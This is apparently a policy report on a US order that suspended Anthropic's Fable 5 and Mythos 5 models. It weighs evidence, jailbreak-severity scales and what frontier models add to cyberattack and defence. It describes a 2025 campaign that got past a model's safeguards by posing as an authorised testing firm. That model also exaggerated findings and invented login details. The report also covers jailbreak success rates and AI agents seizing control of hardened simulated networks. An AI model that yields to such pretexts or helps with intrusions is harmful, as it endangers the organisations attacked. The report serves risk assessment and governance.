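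The letter's signatories did not all think AI should be regulated. They wanted any regulation to come from a democratic rulemaking process and to rest on scientific evaluations that industry and academics had helped design. They also asked for transparent and fair enforcement that gave companies time to fix problems, and for restrictions no broader than public safety required. They did not discuss nationality. Their letter supports the claim that this order was unjustified, which is different from Abiri and Kochenov's claim that citizenship is the wrong test.

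Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security company Embroidery, complained that the letter's statements "contradict each other". If Mythos is nothing special, defenders lost little when it went offline, and if it is the best tool available, it is also the best tool for attackers. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who himself opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat.

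The contradiction is smaller than Korman suggests. When the signatories said that other models could match the result, they meant the specific behaviour in Amazon's research. They could also believe, without contradicting themselves, that Mythos was better over a whole day's work. But in that case the danger depends on whether Fable 5's safeguards would hold against a more serious attempt, and the letter says little about that beyond noting that security people had joked about how strict the safeguards were.

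Most signatories also relied on secondhand accounts of the research. Katie Moussouris, who had read it and earlier advised on the Wassenaar controls, called the restriction on Fable 5 "heavy handed". She told CyberScoop that finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix was "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security".

### What the critics want instead

Opposition to the order united people who disagree about what should replace it. Some of them would let the government ban a model outright.

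On the night of the order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process, and on 30 June it asked for rules that applied equally to all frontier developers. Its chief executive, Amodei, had already described how such a power would work in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed compulsory third-party testing for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate those three dangers. The proposal doesn't distinguish between users by nationality, so a model that failed would be closed to Americans too, which makes the proposal stricter in that respect than Lutnick's letter.

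Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process if Washington is going to treat models as assets it can switch on and off. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also objected on rule-of-law grounds to governing AI by ad hoc executive action. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* makes the most specific proposal. Officials would publish the capabilities that trigger a review and say how severe a flaw must be to count as an emergency. Before suspending a model already in public use, they would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. An emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

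The Atlantic Council concedes that the restriction might still have happened under its rules, and Lutnick withdrew his order 12 days before its time limit would have run out. Legislation is also slow, and Amodei himself writes that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI may change completely. Anthropic would gain commercially from equal treatment, since its rivals went on selling their models while its best two were offline. But that does not weaken the case for published rules. Senator Mark Warner criticised the June order while allowing that some export restrictions might be justified, and his position makes sense only if a public standard distinguishes the justified ones from the rest.

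Other critics would decide access for each customer through vetting and monitoring. A month before the order, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) asked Cairncross to expand controlled access for trusted defenders. Abiri and Kochenov also prefer stronger safeguards, monitoring and vetted access for dangerous uses. The Glasswing programme and the exemption of 26 June already worked roughly this way. Vetting would admit the French researcher, but it would keep out the malicious American only if someone detected his intent.

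The Chinese operators who misused Anthropic's models in 2025 got past the safeguards by posing as a cybersecurity firm carrying out authorised tests. Cody argues that nothing in such prompts distinguishes an authorised test from a real intrusion. Checking whether the firm existed and whether its supposed clients had hired it might have exposed the operators, but such checks are practical for a few hundred organisations and hardly possible for hundreds of millions of consumers.

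Monitoring also burdens honest users. Anthropic says its data retention rule for Fable "carries real costs for us with customers". Strict safeguards can also push defenders towards foreign models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate because American models kept refusing to help. Five Democratic senators told the administration about this in a letter published in August (U.S. Senate, 2026).

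R Street argues that banks' "know your customer" checks are no precedent because the law behind them does not cover AI companies. Congress could change that law. The practical burden of vetting users is a better objection, but it applies to a nationality rule as well. After the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). A company that has to collect passports from everyone already bears much of the expense of vetting its users, but learns less about them than it would by vetting them.

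Vetting can also be unfair. Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the British defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what an applicant can do after a refusal. Each laboratory now invents its own scheme, and each government negotiates its own terms. Some security researchers do not know exactly what kind of access they have, and the EU's code of practice tells developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it. Hurel calls this fragmentation, and warns that a laboratory bargaining alone with a government is easier to pressure than one that can point to an industry-wide standard.

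Hurel also argues that the debate over who may use closed frontier models distracts from other risks. An order about two closed models does not address these risks. An attacker's success depends not only on the model but also on skill and on scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a long series of steps. Open-weight models have come much closer to the frontier on cybersecurity tests. Many organisations still lack proper login controls, protection against phishing, or a way to check the software they buy.

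Hurel accepts, however, that closed models still have an advantage in the hardest exploitation work, and that there are reasonable arguments for giving different users different levels of access. The 2025 campaign, her main example of what good scaffolding can do, ran on a closed American model. Officials can restrict a hosted model and fix login systems at the same time. She says only that the frontier "might capture too much attention", and offers no evidence that any agency neglected basic security because of it.

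### What the shutdown cost

The nationality rule never operated as Lutnick wrote it, because Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone. Much of the disruption therefore came from Anthropic having no warning and no way to check citizenship. An order with three months' notice might have spared American customers altogether. It would still have excluded foreign employees and allied agencies, because Lutnick deliberately included them.

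The shutdown also lasted only eighteen days, and nobody has published a count of the attacks it prevented or of the break-ins that happened because a defender lacked a tool. There are figures for how many people and organisations the order affected, but much less information on how badly it affected them.

Defenders have the best-documented complaint. Project Glasswing had roughly 200 members by June, according to SC Media, and Cody reports that it had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities before the shutdown. It had been running for about nine weeks, so at that rate, a complete halt for the two weeks before the first American organisations got Mythos 5 back would have delayed roughly 2,000 discoveries.

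The real number was probably lower. Mythos 5 went offline after three days, so the members must have made nearly all their discoveries with the earlier Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover. Members who kept the preview lost only Mythos 5's improvements over it. A delayed discovery also does damage only if an attacker finds the flaw in the meantime, or if the owner would have patched it promptly.

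Korman pointed out that most security teams had never had access to Mythos. They lost Fable 5, but the older model that handled its sensitive cybersecurity requests stayed online, so the shutdown barely affected those requests. The teams did lose Fable's general programming ability, which helps them write and repair code.

Foreign employees at Anthropic could not use the company's newest models for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that such a control might exclude the researchers needed to fix the fault, and that over time it would make foreign talent hard to keep. Anthropic built a new filter before the order ended, so the restriction did not prevent a fix. The longer-term loss of talent is plausible but unmeasured, and no source gives the number of employees affected. Companies that handle military technology also limit what foreign staff can do, but their employees generally know this when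 they take the job. Anthropic's foreign engineers lost access on a Friday evening to models some of them had helped build.

For AI developers, the main harm was uncertainty. The U.S. Senate letter warns that companies may delay releases, and that customers may avoid building American models into important work, if the government can withdraw them without notice. Besides these predictions, the senators give one market figure, which is that the share price of a Chinese laboratory on a U.S. trade blacklist roughly doubled after the suspension. They do not name the laboratory or say how long the rise took, and share prices move for many reasons, so at most the figure suggests that investors expected Chinese companies to benefit. The senators also acknowledge that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns.

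Allied governments had only recently gained access to Mythos when the order came. Canada received access earlier in June, according to BetaKit's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*, and Australian security agencies received a preview about two weeks before the order. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported in early July that Australians could use Fable 5 again after the controls ended, but that the agencies had not regained access to Mythos. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, said only that it was working with the United States and other partners and remained committed to cooperation.

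An American official could reply that allies lost access for a few weeks after having it for about two, and that public users everywhere got Fable 5 back on the same day as Americans. But the allies cared less about the length of the interruption than about how it happened. Washington had shown that it could shut out friendly governments without telling them why, and Lutnick kept the power to do so again.

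### Plans for sovereign models

R Street predicted that the order would work as an advertisement for "sovereign" AI, meaning models that a country can build and run without depending on a foreign supplier. Officials and companies in several countries were already moving in that direction. Hurel cites two announcements from around the time of the order:

- The European Commission presented a European Technological Sovereignty Package. It includes a strategy for open-source software with European AI tools, and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act to expand the infrastructure that frontier models need.
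- In Britain, a coalition of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said it would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

Canada responded with more alarm than plans. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call". He had a commercial reason to say so, because Cohere sells an alternative to American models. In Australia, Niusha Shafiabady of the Australian Catholic University called for models designed around Australian values, rules and industries.

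None of this measures the order's effect. Large government packages and industrial coalitions take months to prepare, so the shutdown is very unlikely to have caused projects announced within weeks of it. Worry about dependence on American technology also predates the order. In 2025, after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February 2026. The June order gave supporters of such projects a vivid example and may have helped them win money or votes, but nobody has yet shown that it did.

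The plans also seem unlikely to succeed soon. Abiri and Kochenov think Europeans have been badly treated, but they call the idea that Europe could build its own frontier model a fiction for the foreseeable future. Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion, American companies control much of the supply of advanced chips, and France's Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, is far behind the leaders. Hurel also doubts that the European plans will bring real independence.

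Allies who cannot build a replacement for American models will probably come back to them, which helps the case for American control, but they can also download a replacement. Hurel notes that Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, and that Singapore's national AI programme builds on it. Singapore chose it before the June order. No official in Washington or Beijing can switch off an open-weight model that a government runs on its own computers, though it may perform less well, and the senators warn of Chinese censorship and espionage.

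## What each side would have to prove

Three days after the June order, Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist in Washington, distinguished two approaches to control in Tech Policy Press. Under the capability-based approach, a government controls a model because the model has some sensitive capability, even if many other models have it too, so it is irrelevant whether users can download a good enough replacement. Under the incremental-risk approach, a government controls a model only if the model materially expands what an adversary could already do with other tools, so the availability of a replacement is close to decisive. Outsiders can't tell which approach officials applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

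### Presence and added risk

To apply a presence test, officials only need to give one model a list of worrying tasks and see whether it completes them. Much of the testing process already exists, because CAISI evaluates American models before release. An added-risk test requires the same work plus current knowledge of every rival model and tool in the world, and officials have to repeat the comparison as rivals improve. Hoefer doubts that the agencies have the technical capacity for this. He expects them to drift towards the presence test because it is easier to administer, whether or not it is the better rule.

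But a test based only on whether a capability is present can cover almost every model. After the June order, Anthropic checked which other models could produce the exploit code in Amazon's research. Every model it tried could, from its own small Haiku 4.5 to the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If officials had treated that ability as enough to justify control, they would have had to restrict at least eight more models, and they could not have switched off the Chinese one.

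Officials could narrow the test by raising the bar, for example to models that can break into a well-defended company network unaided. Few models would meet it at first, but more would every few months. To decide when to move the bar, officials would have to look at what else was available, which is most of what an added-risk test requires. Developers already set such thresholds for their own models, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that some treat a threshold as a reason not to release a model and others as a reason to add safeguards. In American aviation, by contrast, a regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

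The added-risk test has its own weakness because its result depends on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the models of some earlier year, the developer's previous model and a competitor's current one. At least six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, refer to competitors' models in their safety policies. A company may then relax its own safeguards if a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker ones.

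*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each new model may look only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk grows to an unacceptable level. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5% (an invented figure), the total would rise by about 63%. For that reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises against comparing a new model with every poorly protected one already in circulation.

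That advice suits an industry-wide rule better than an order against one company. Such an order can prevent only the harm that people couldn't do with other available tools, so today's tools are the right baseline for judging it. A 2023 baseline would help a legislature decide how much total risk to tolerate from all developers.

### The burden on each side

Supporters of an order have to prove that the model makes dangerous users more capable, that those users have no adequate substitute, that the order would stop them, and that its benefits would exceed its costs. Their case fails if they can't prove all four.

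Evidence of uplift starts with an estimate of how much harm people would do without the model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) builds that estimate from historical rates, case studies and expert judgement, then estimates the harm again with language models in use. The difference is the added risk. For Mythos 5, supporters can cite its developer, Anthropic, which says the model finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other. For Fable 5, they would need to show that an attacker could get past the safeguards and use those abilities.

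US export rules already contain a test for substitutes, called foreign availability. According to the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, officials consider whether an item of comparable quality is actually available from a non-US source in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers a control against an adversary ineffective if keeping it would not restrict the supply of items that contribute significantly to that country's military strength.

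Only foreign sources count under this test, so it might help Anthropic that Kimi K2.7 could reproduce Amazon's findings, but not that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could. A model that anyone can download is available in unlimited quantity, so the dispute would mainly be about quality. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 768* lists useful kinds of evidence and cautions that one example is not usually enough. Officials have published no such assessment of either Anthropic model.

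To show that a nationality rule would stop the relevant users, supporters need records of how earlier misusers got their accounts. The Chinese operators' use of Anthropic's models in 2025 strengthens the case only if a nationality check would have exposed them. Supporters also have to account for harm to allies. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, point out that allied customers, some of them government bodies, had no remedy under their contracts when the models went offline. The export control statute, as printed by GovInfo, requires officials to weigh some of these issues: foreign development of an emerging technology, the effect of controls on its development in the United States, and how well controls limit its spread.

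Opponents have an easier task because they need to prove only one of three things: that substitutes exist, that the rule misses the likely misusers, or that a narrower measure would work as well. But each takes more evidence than critics of the June order have usually offered. Anthropic's tests showed that other models could reproduce one set of findings, but not that they could replace Mythos 5 throughout a long attack. An example of a malicious American proves that a nationality rule has a gap, but it doesn't show how many attackers would use that gap. Critics who prefer vetting or better filters also need to show how many attackers those measures would stop.

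The government should carry the main burden of proof because it is restricting other people and holds much of the evidence. The irreversibility argument justifies acting first on weaker evidence, but the government should still prove its case within days or weeks.

### Checking the secret evidence

Amazon's research and the NSA's reported check of it remain unpublished, and any intelligence about Chinese access to Mythos is secret. Anthropic holds the account records that might show who tried to misuse Fable 5.

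Independent evaluators could settle the technical dispute without seeing any intelligence. They would need Amazon's prompts, the code it tested and a copy of Fable 5 with its original safeguards. They could run the same prompts on Fable 5 and on other models available in June, and have security experts grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They could publish the number of models that matched Fable 5 and keep the prompts secret. Every model would need equally good tools, because a model that fails alone may succeed with a little help. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos finished the attack in the consultancy's test until the testers added a cheap harness.

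A public test for substitutes is feasible. On 23 July, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI published a comparison of its cyber abilities with those of leading closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so they were not comparing the products customers get, and that Kimi K3's overall score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

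There is less agreement on who should run such tests after a jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, proposes that CAISI and the NSA receive reports, reproduce each attack, test it on models across the industry and rate its severity. Both have the expertise, but CAISI belongs to the department that issued the June order, and the NSA had reportedly pressed for controls before Fable 5 came out.

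*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) instead proposes a clearinghouse outside both government and the companies. It would work like the CERT Coordination Center, which has taken reports of software flaws and arranged fixes among vendors since 1988. At present developers mostly grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, by unpublished rules, and have a reason to grade low. Many reporting programmes also require confidentiality agreements so broad that researchers can't warn a government or another developer. Anthropic's new programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is an exception, since anyone may report one without signing such an agreement.

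Somebody with a security clearance and no stake in the order would have to examine the intelligence and Anthropic's records together to establish who was behind an account or whether a Chinese group got into Mythos, because no laboratory test can show either.

### Scoring a jailbreak

The four criteria that Anthropic and its partners proposed on 30 June amount to an added-risk test for jailbreaks. In early July, Anthropic published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. No later version seems to have appeared.

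- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Many false results lower the score, because the attacker then needs the expertise to sort them.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
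- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. The relevant skill here is in handling language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A published one gets full marks, and one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores zero.

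The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which others may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if no fix is likely soon. But if capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. A jailbreak that is public, easy to use and effective against many targets would therefore count as harmless if attackers could already do everything it allows.

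Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same behaviour today scores zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. This is sensible, but the score depends heavily on what the assessor knows about other tools, and for now the assessor is usually the developer.

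CNAS's proposal also has four criteria: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth, which has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft, is whether the jailbreak works for a single question, a longer conversation or a long stretch of autonomous work. CNAS would match the response to the severity, from a patch through identity checks to cutting off public access. None of the responses it lists sorts users by nationality. A severe jailbreak is a good reason to suspend a model until the developer fixes it, but not a reason to let Americans keep using it in the meantime.

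### An example with invented numbers

A simple formula shows how the pieces of evidence fit together:

Net benefit = T × (a × h − d × b) − F

T is the number of months until a substitute appears. The monthly harm from misuse is h, and a is the share of it that the rule stops. The monthly benefit to defenders is b, and d is the share of it that they lose. F is the one-off harm from disruption. All the values here are invented, in arbitrary units: T = 6, h = 10, b = 4 and F = 5.

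Suppose a nationality rule prevents half the harm but removes 90% of the benefit to defenders, because honest users obey it and many security teams include foreigners. Each month it prevents 5 units of harm and loses 3.6 units of defence, a net gain of 1.4. Over six months the gain is 8.4, or 3.4 after subtracting 5 units for disruption. The rule takes about 3.6 months to make up for the disruption, so it does more harm than good if a substitute arrives sooner or officials withdraw the rule after 18 days.

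| Rule (all values invented) | Harm stopped (a) | Defence lost (d) | Monthly gain | Net benefit over 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality rule | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Screening by use | 0.6 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 26.2 |
| Screening by use, easily evaded | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −3.8 |
| Shutdown for everyone | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 31.0 |

Screening by use does far better than the nationality rule, mainly because defenders keep most of their access. The nationality rule does better if screening stops less than 22% of the harm, which could happen with a weakly protected model. FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found that the cost of reliably defeating their safeguards varied more than a hundredfold. But attackers can evade a nationality rule too. If it stopped less than 36% of the harm, it would do more harm than good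 every month, so a longer wait for a substitute would make the result worse.

A shutdown for everyone scores highest, which is a reason to doubt the formula. The score is high partly because the invented harm is two and a half times the invented defensive benefit. If the two were equal, a shutdown would have no net monthly benefit and would still cause 5 units of disruption. The formula also counts only defenders' benefits, leaving out everyone who uses the model for ordinary software or research. Screening would affect those people little, but a shutdown would end their use of the model entirely.

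The formula also treats every month alike, although the danger falls as defenders patch flaws, and defenders who lose access in the first month leave more holes for attackers in the second. A restriction may also change T, either delaying a substitute by making distillation harder or bringing it forward by persuading other countries to pay for one. If some defenders refuse to use a Chinese substitute, their losses will continue after T. The damage to foreign customers' trust also continues after T, and F leaves it out if officials count only the immediate disruption.

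Governments may also disagree about whose losses to count. If Washington counted only American defenders, d might fall from 0.9 to 0.3, and the nationality rule's net benefit would rise from 3.4 to 17.8, even though a hospital in Toronto would lose just as much.

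## What frontier models add to cyberattack and cyberdefence

Supporters of control have to show that frontier models make attackers more capable. Their strongest evidence came out on 1 December 2026, when Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that, in every run they completed, two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network the institute had ever built. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had meanwhile been recording how real attackers used AI, and most of those uses were much less sophisticated.

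### The Zero Energy test

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must plan and carry out a multi-step attack alone. AISI deliberately left a way into its earlier ranges for models to find. Its new range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). It imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build the range and that the NCSC helped review its security design.

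The testers told each model to take administrative control of the research part of the network, without saying how. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 11, and an unrelated equipment fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

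Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence that the model usually succeeds on this network. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed in all twelve runs less than one time in twenty. But all the runs were on the same network, so they don't measure how often the model would get into a different one.

For the first time on its ranges, AISI also saw models form hypotheses about the network, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools. Learning to block known techniques gives defenders less protection against a model that can work out new ones than against one that can only repeat them.

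Several conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the safeguards OpenAI applies to the public product. Automated protection software was running, but nobody was monitoring for intruders or responding to them. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they began much like an intruder who already had a foothold but no login credentials. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches.

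Other conditions were less favourable to the models, which had no internet access and no human help. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer ways in. AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Zorz adds that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. By Hoefer's distinction, the test therefore shows that a dangerous capability is present but gives only indirect evidence of added risk. That evidence is that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's July model, failed under the same conditions, so an attacker using either Astra model would have got in where one relying on Sol would not. AISI has not yet tested other developers' models on Zero Energy, so it is unknown whether an attacker could have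 done as well with one of those.

OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level, if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI has given GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and AISI considers that its own results support this, mainly under the second condition, because a simulation cannot establish what a model would do to many real systems.

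The public gets a more restricted product than the one AISI tested. In its own cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would still have a better than even chance of getting at least one through. But OpenAI monitors accounts it considers risky and refuses more of their requests, so repeated attempts might fail more often. One forbidden answer is also much less useful than 15 hours of uninterrupted help.

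### From April to November

In April, AISI had been much less sure what a model could do to a well-defended network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes an easier range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company that AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

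Mythos Preview also passed 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises, which test single skills. No model could complete exercises at this level before April 2025. Mythos Preview got stuck on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version finished both ranges when AISI tested it a month later.

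| Model | Range | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones (weak defences, planted route) | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | Cooling Tower (industrial equipment) | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy (stronger defences, no planted route) | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
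| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The improvement on The Last Ones between April and May could be luck, since each result comes from ten attempts. AISI calls Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot quantify the difference. Even so, the best result rose in about seven months from three successes in ten attempts on a weakly defended network to twelve in twelve on a hardened one.

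Both Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the progress. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges, which AISI took as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. An order against Anthropic alone could therefore contain this kind of capability only briefly.

In November 2025, AISI also estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, a rate that would nearly triple them in a year. In February 2026, it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which would multiply them almost sixfold in a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported in May that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded even the faster estimate. It was unclear then whether the new models were a single jump or the start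 of a faster trend, but AISI has since said it sees no sign of the acceleration slowing.

Two sets of tests on real software support the same conclusion, though both come from parties with some interest in the results. The testing company Irregular worked with OpenAI to try GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges built on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra still failed more than 60%, so success on Zero Energy does not mean that it can break into every system.

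Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* examines what an ordinary attacker could do with models anyone can buy. The company asked seven of these models to find the same real, critical flaw in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. The flaw was not in their training data. It was out of reach in May, cost $43 to find in July, and cost about $4 in September. Xint sells AI security testing and tried only one flaw, which may not be typical. A downward trend is still plausible, because the median cost of breaking into Zero Energy also fell, by about 60%, from one version of the Astra models to the next.

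### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Finding a flaw and exploiting it take different skills. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence on each skill and reached different answers for the two.

Epoch combined about fifteen tests of how well models exploit security flaws into an index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some earlier comparisons had rated the two models equal because they used an early version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored near the maximum. If progress had kept to the old trend, frontier models would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November.

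Epoch also collected results for Mythos 5, which succeeded 36.7% of the time in one test of complete attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. A Glasswing member who still had Mythos Preview during the June shutdown therefore lost 7.5 percentage points on this test. A criminal who had completely defeated Fable 5's safeguards might have gained about 20 points over using Opus 4.8 without safeguards. That gain is real but much smaller than the difference between having an AI model and having none.

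The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch counted serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations, and the total was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The rise began when Mythos Preview came out, but Anthropic was also giving Glasswing members up to $100 million in credits to use its models, so they could suddenly spend much more on searching. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if run on the same scale. The security start-up AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

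The maintainers of curl, a very widely used piece of code for transferring data, gave Mythos Preview one of its hardest tests. Several AI tools had reportedly scanned curl already. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch takes this to mean that older models were already very good at finding flaws, but curl may instead have had few flaws left to find. Results from one project are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

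Other users were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought Mythos Preview was as good as an elite security researcher, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, said that frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws probably came from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered. It raises fewer false alarms partly because it can write working exploits, which prove that a flaw is real. A filter that blocks exploit-writing therefore also makes the model less useful to people deciding which flaws to repair.

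### What attackers have done with AI

The Chinese operators who misused Claude in 2025 had a much weaker model than any of these. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic said it believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with human operators making a handful of important decisions in each campaign. The group got into only a few of its roughly 30 targets. The model sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its output.

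This account comes from Anthropic, whose product the group misused, and the company published too little for outsiders to confirm who was responsible. Even so, the operation shows the limits of the models available in 2025, since people still had to choose the targets and correct the errors.

For most of 2026, frontier models affected real attacks less than test results suggested they might. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, suggests that this is because most criminals want easy money and can still make it with flaws that are years old, so they have little reason to pay for new ones.

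By late November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were connecting software made for authorised security testing to cheap open models, or to models bought from illegal resellers, which made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would otherwise lack.

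These attacks are therefore poor evidence for restricting frontier models. An order against Mythos 5 would not have affected an attacker using an open model to exploit an old flaw. Illegal resellers are also a problem for any rule based on nationality, because the developer sees only the reseller's account, not the customer using it.

The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that more than 100,000 software flaws had entered public records in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, which implies that the number of exploited flaws has risen too.

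The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has held steady while the total has doubled, so twice as many flaws have been exploited. On these figures, attackers have used about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those from 2025. The 2026 number may still rise, since attackers' use of a flaw may go unnoticed until months after the flaw is discovered.

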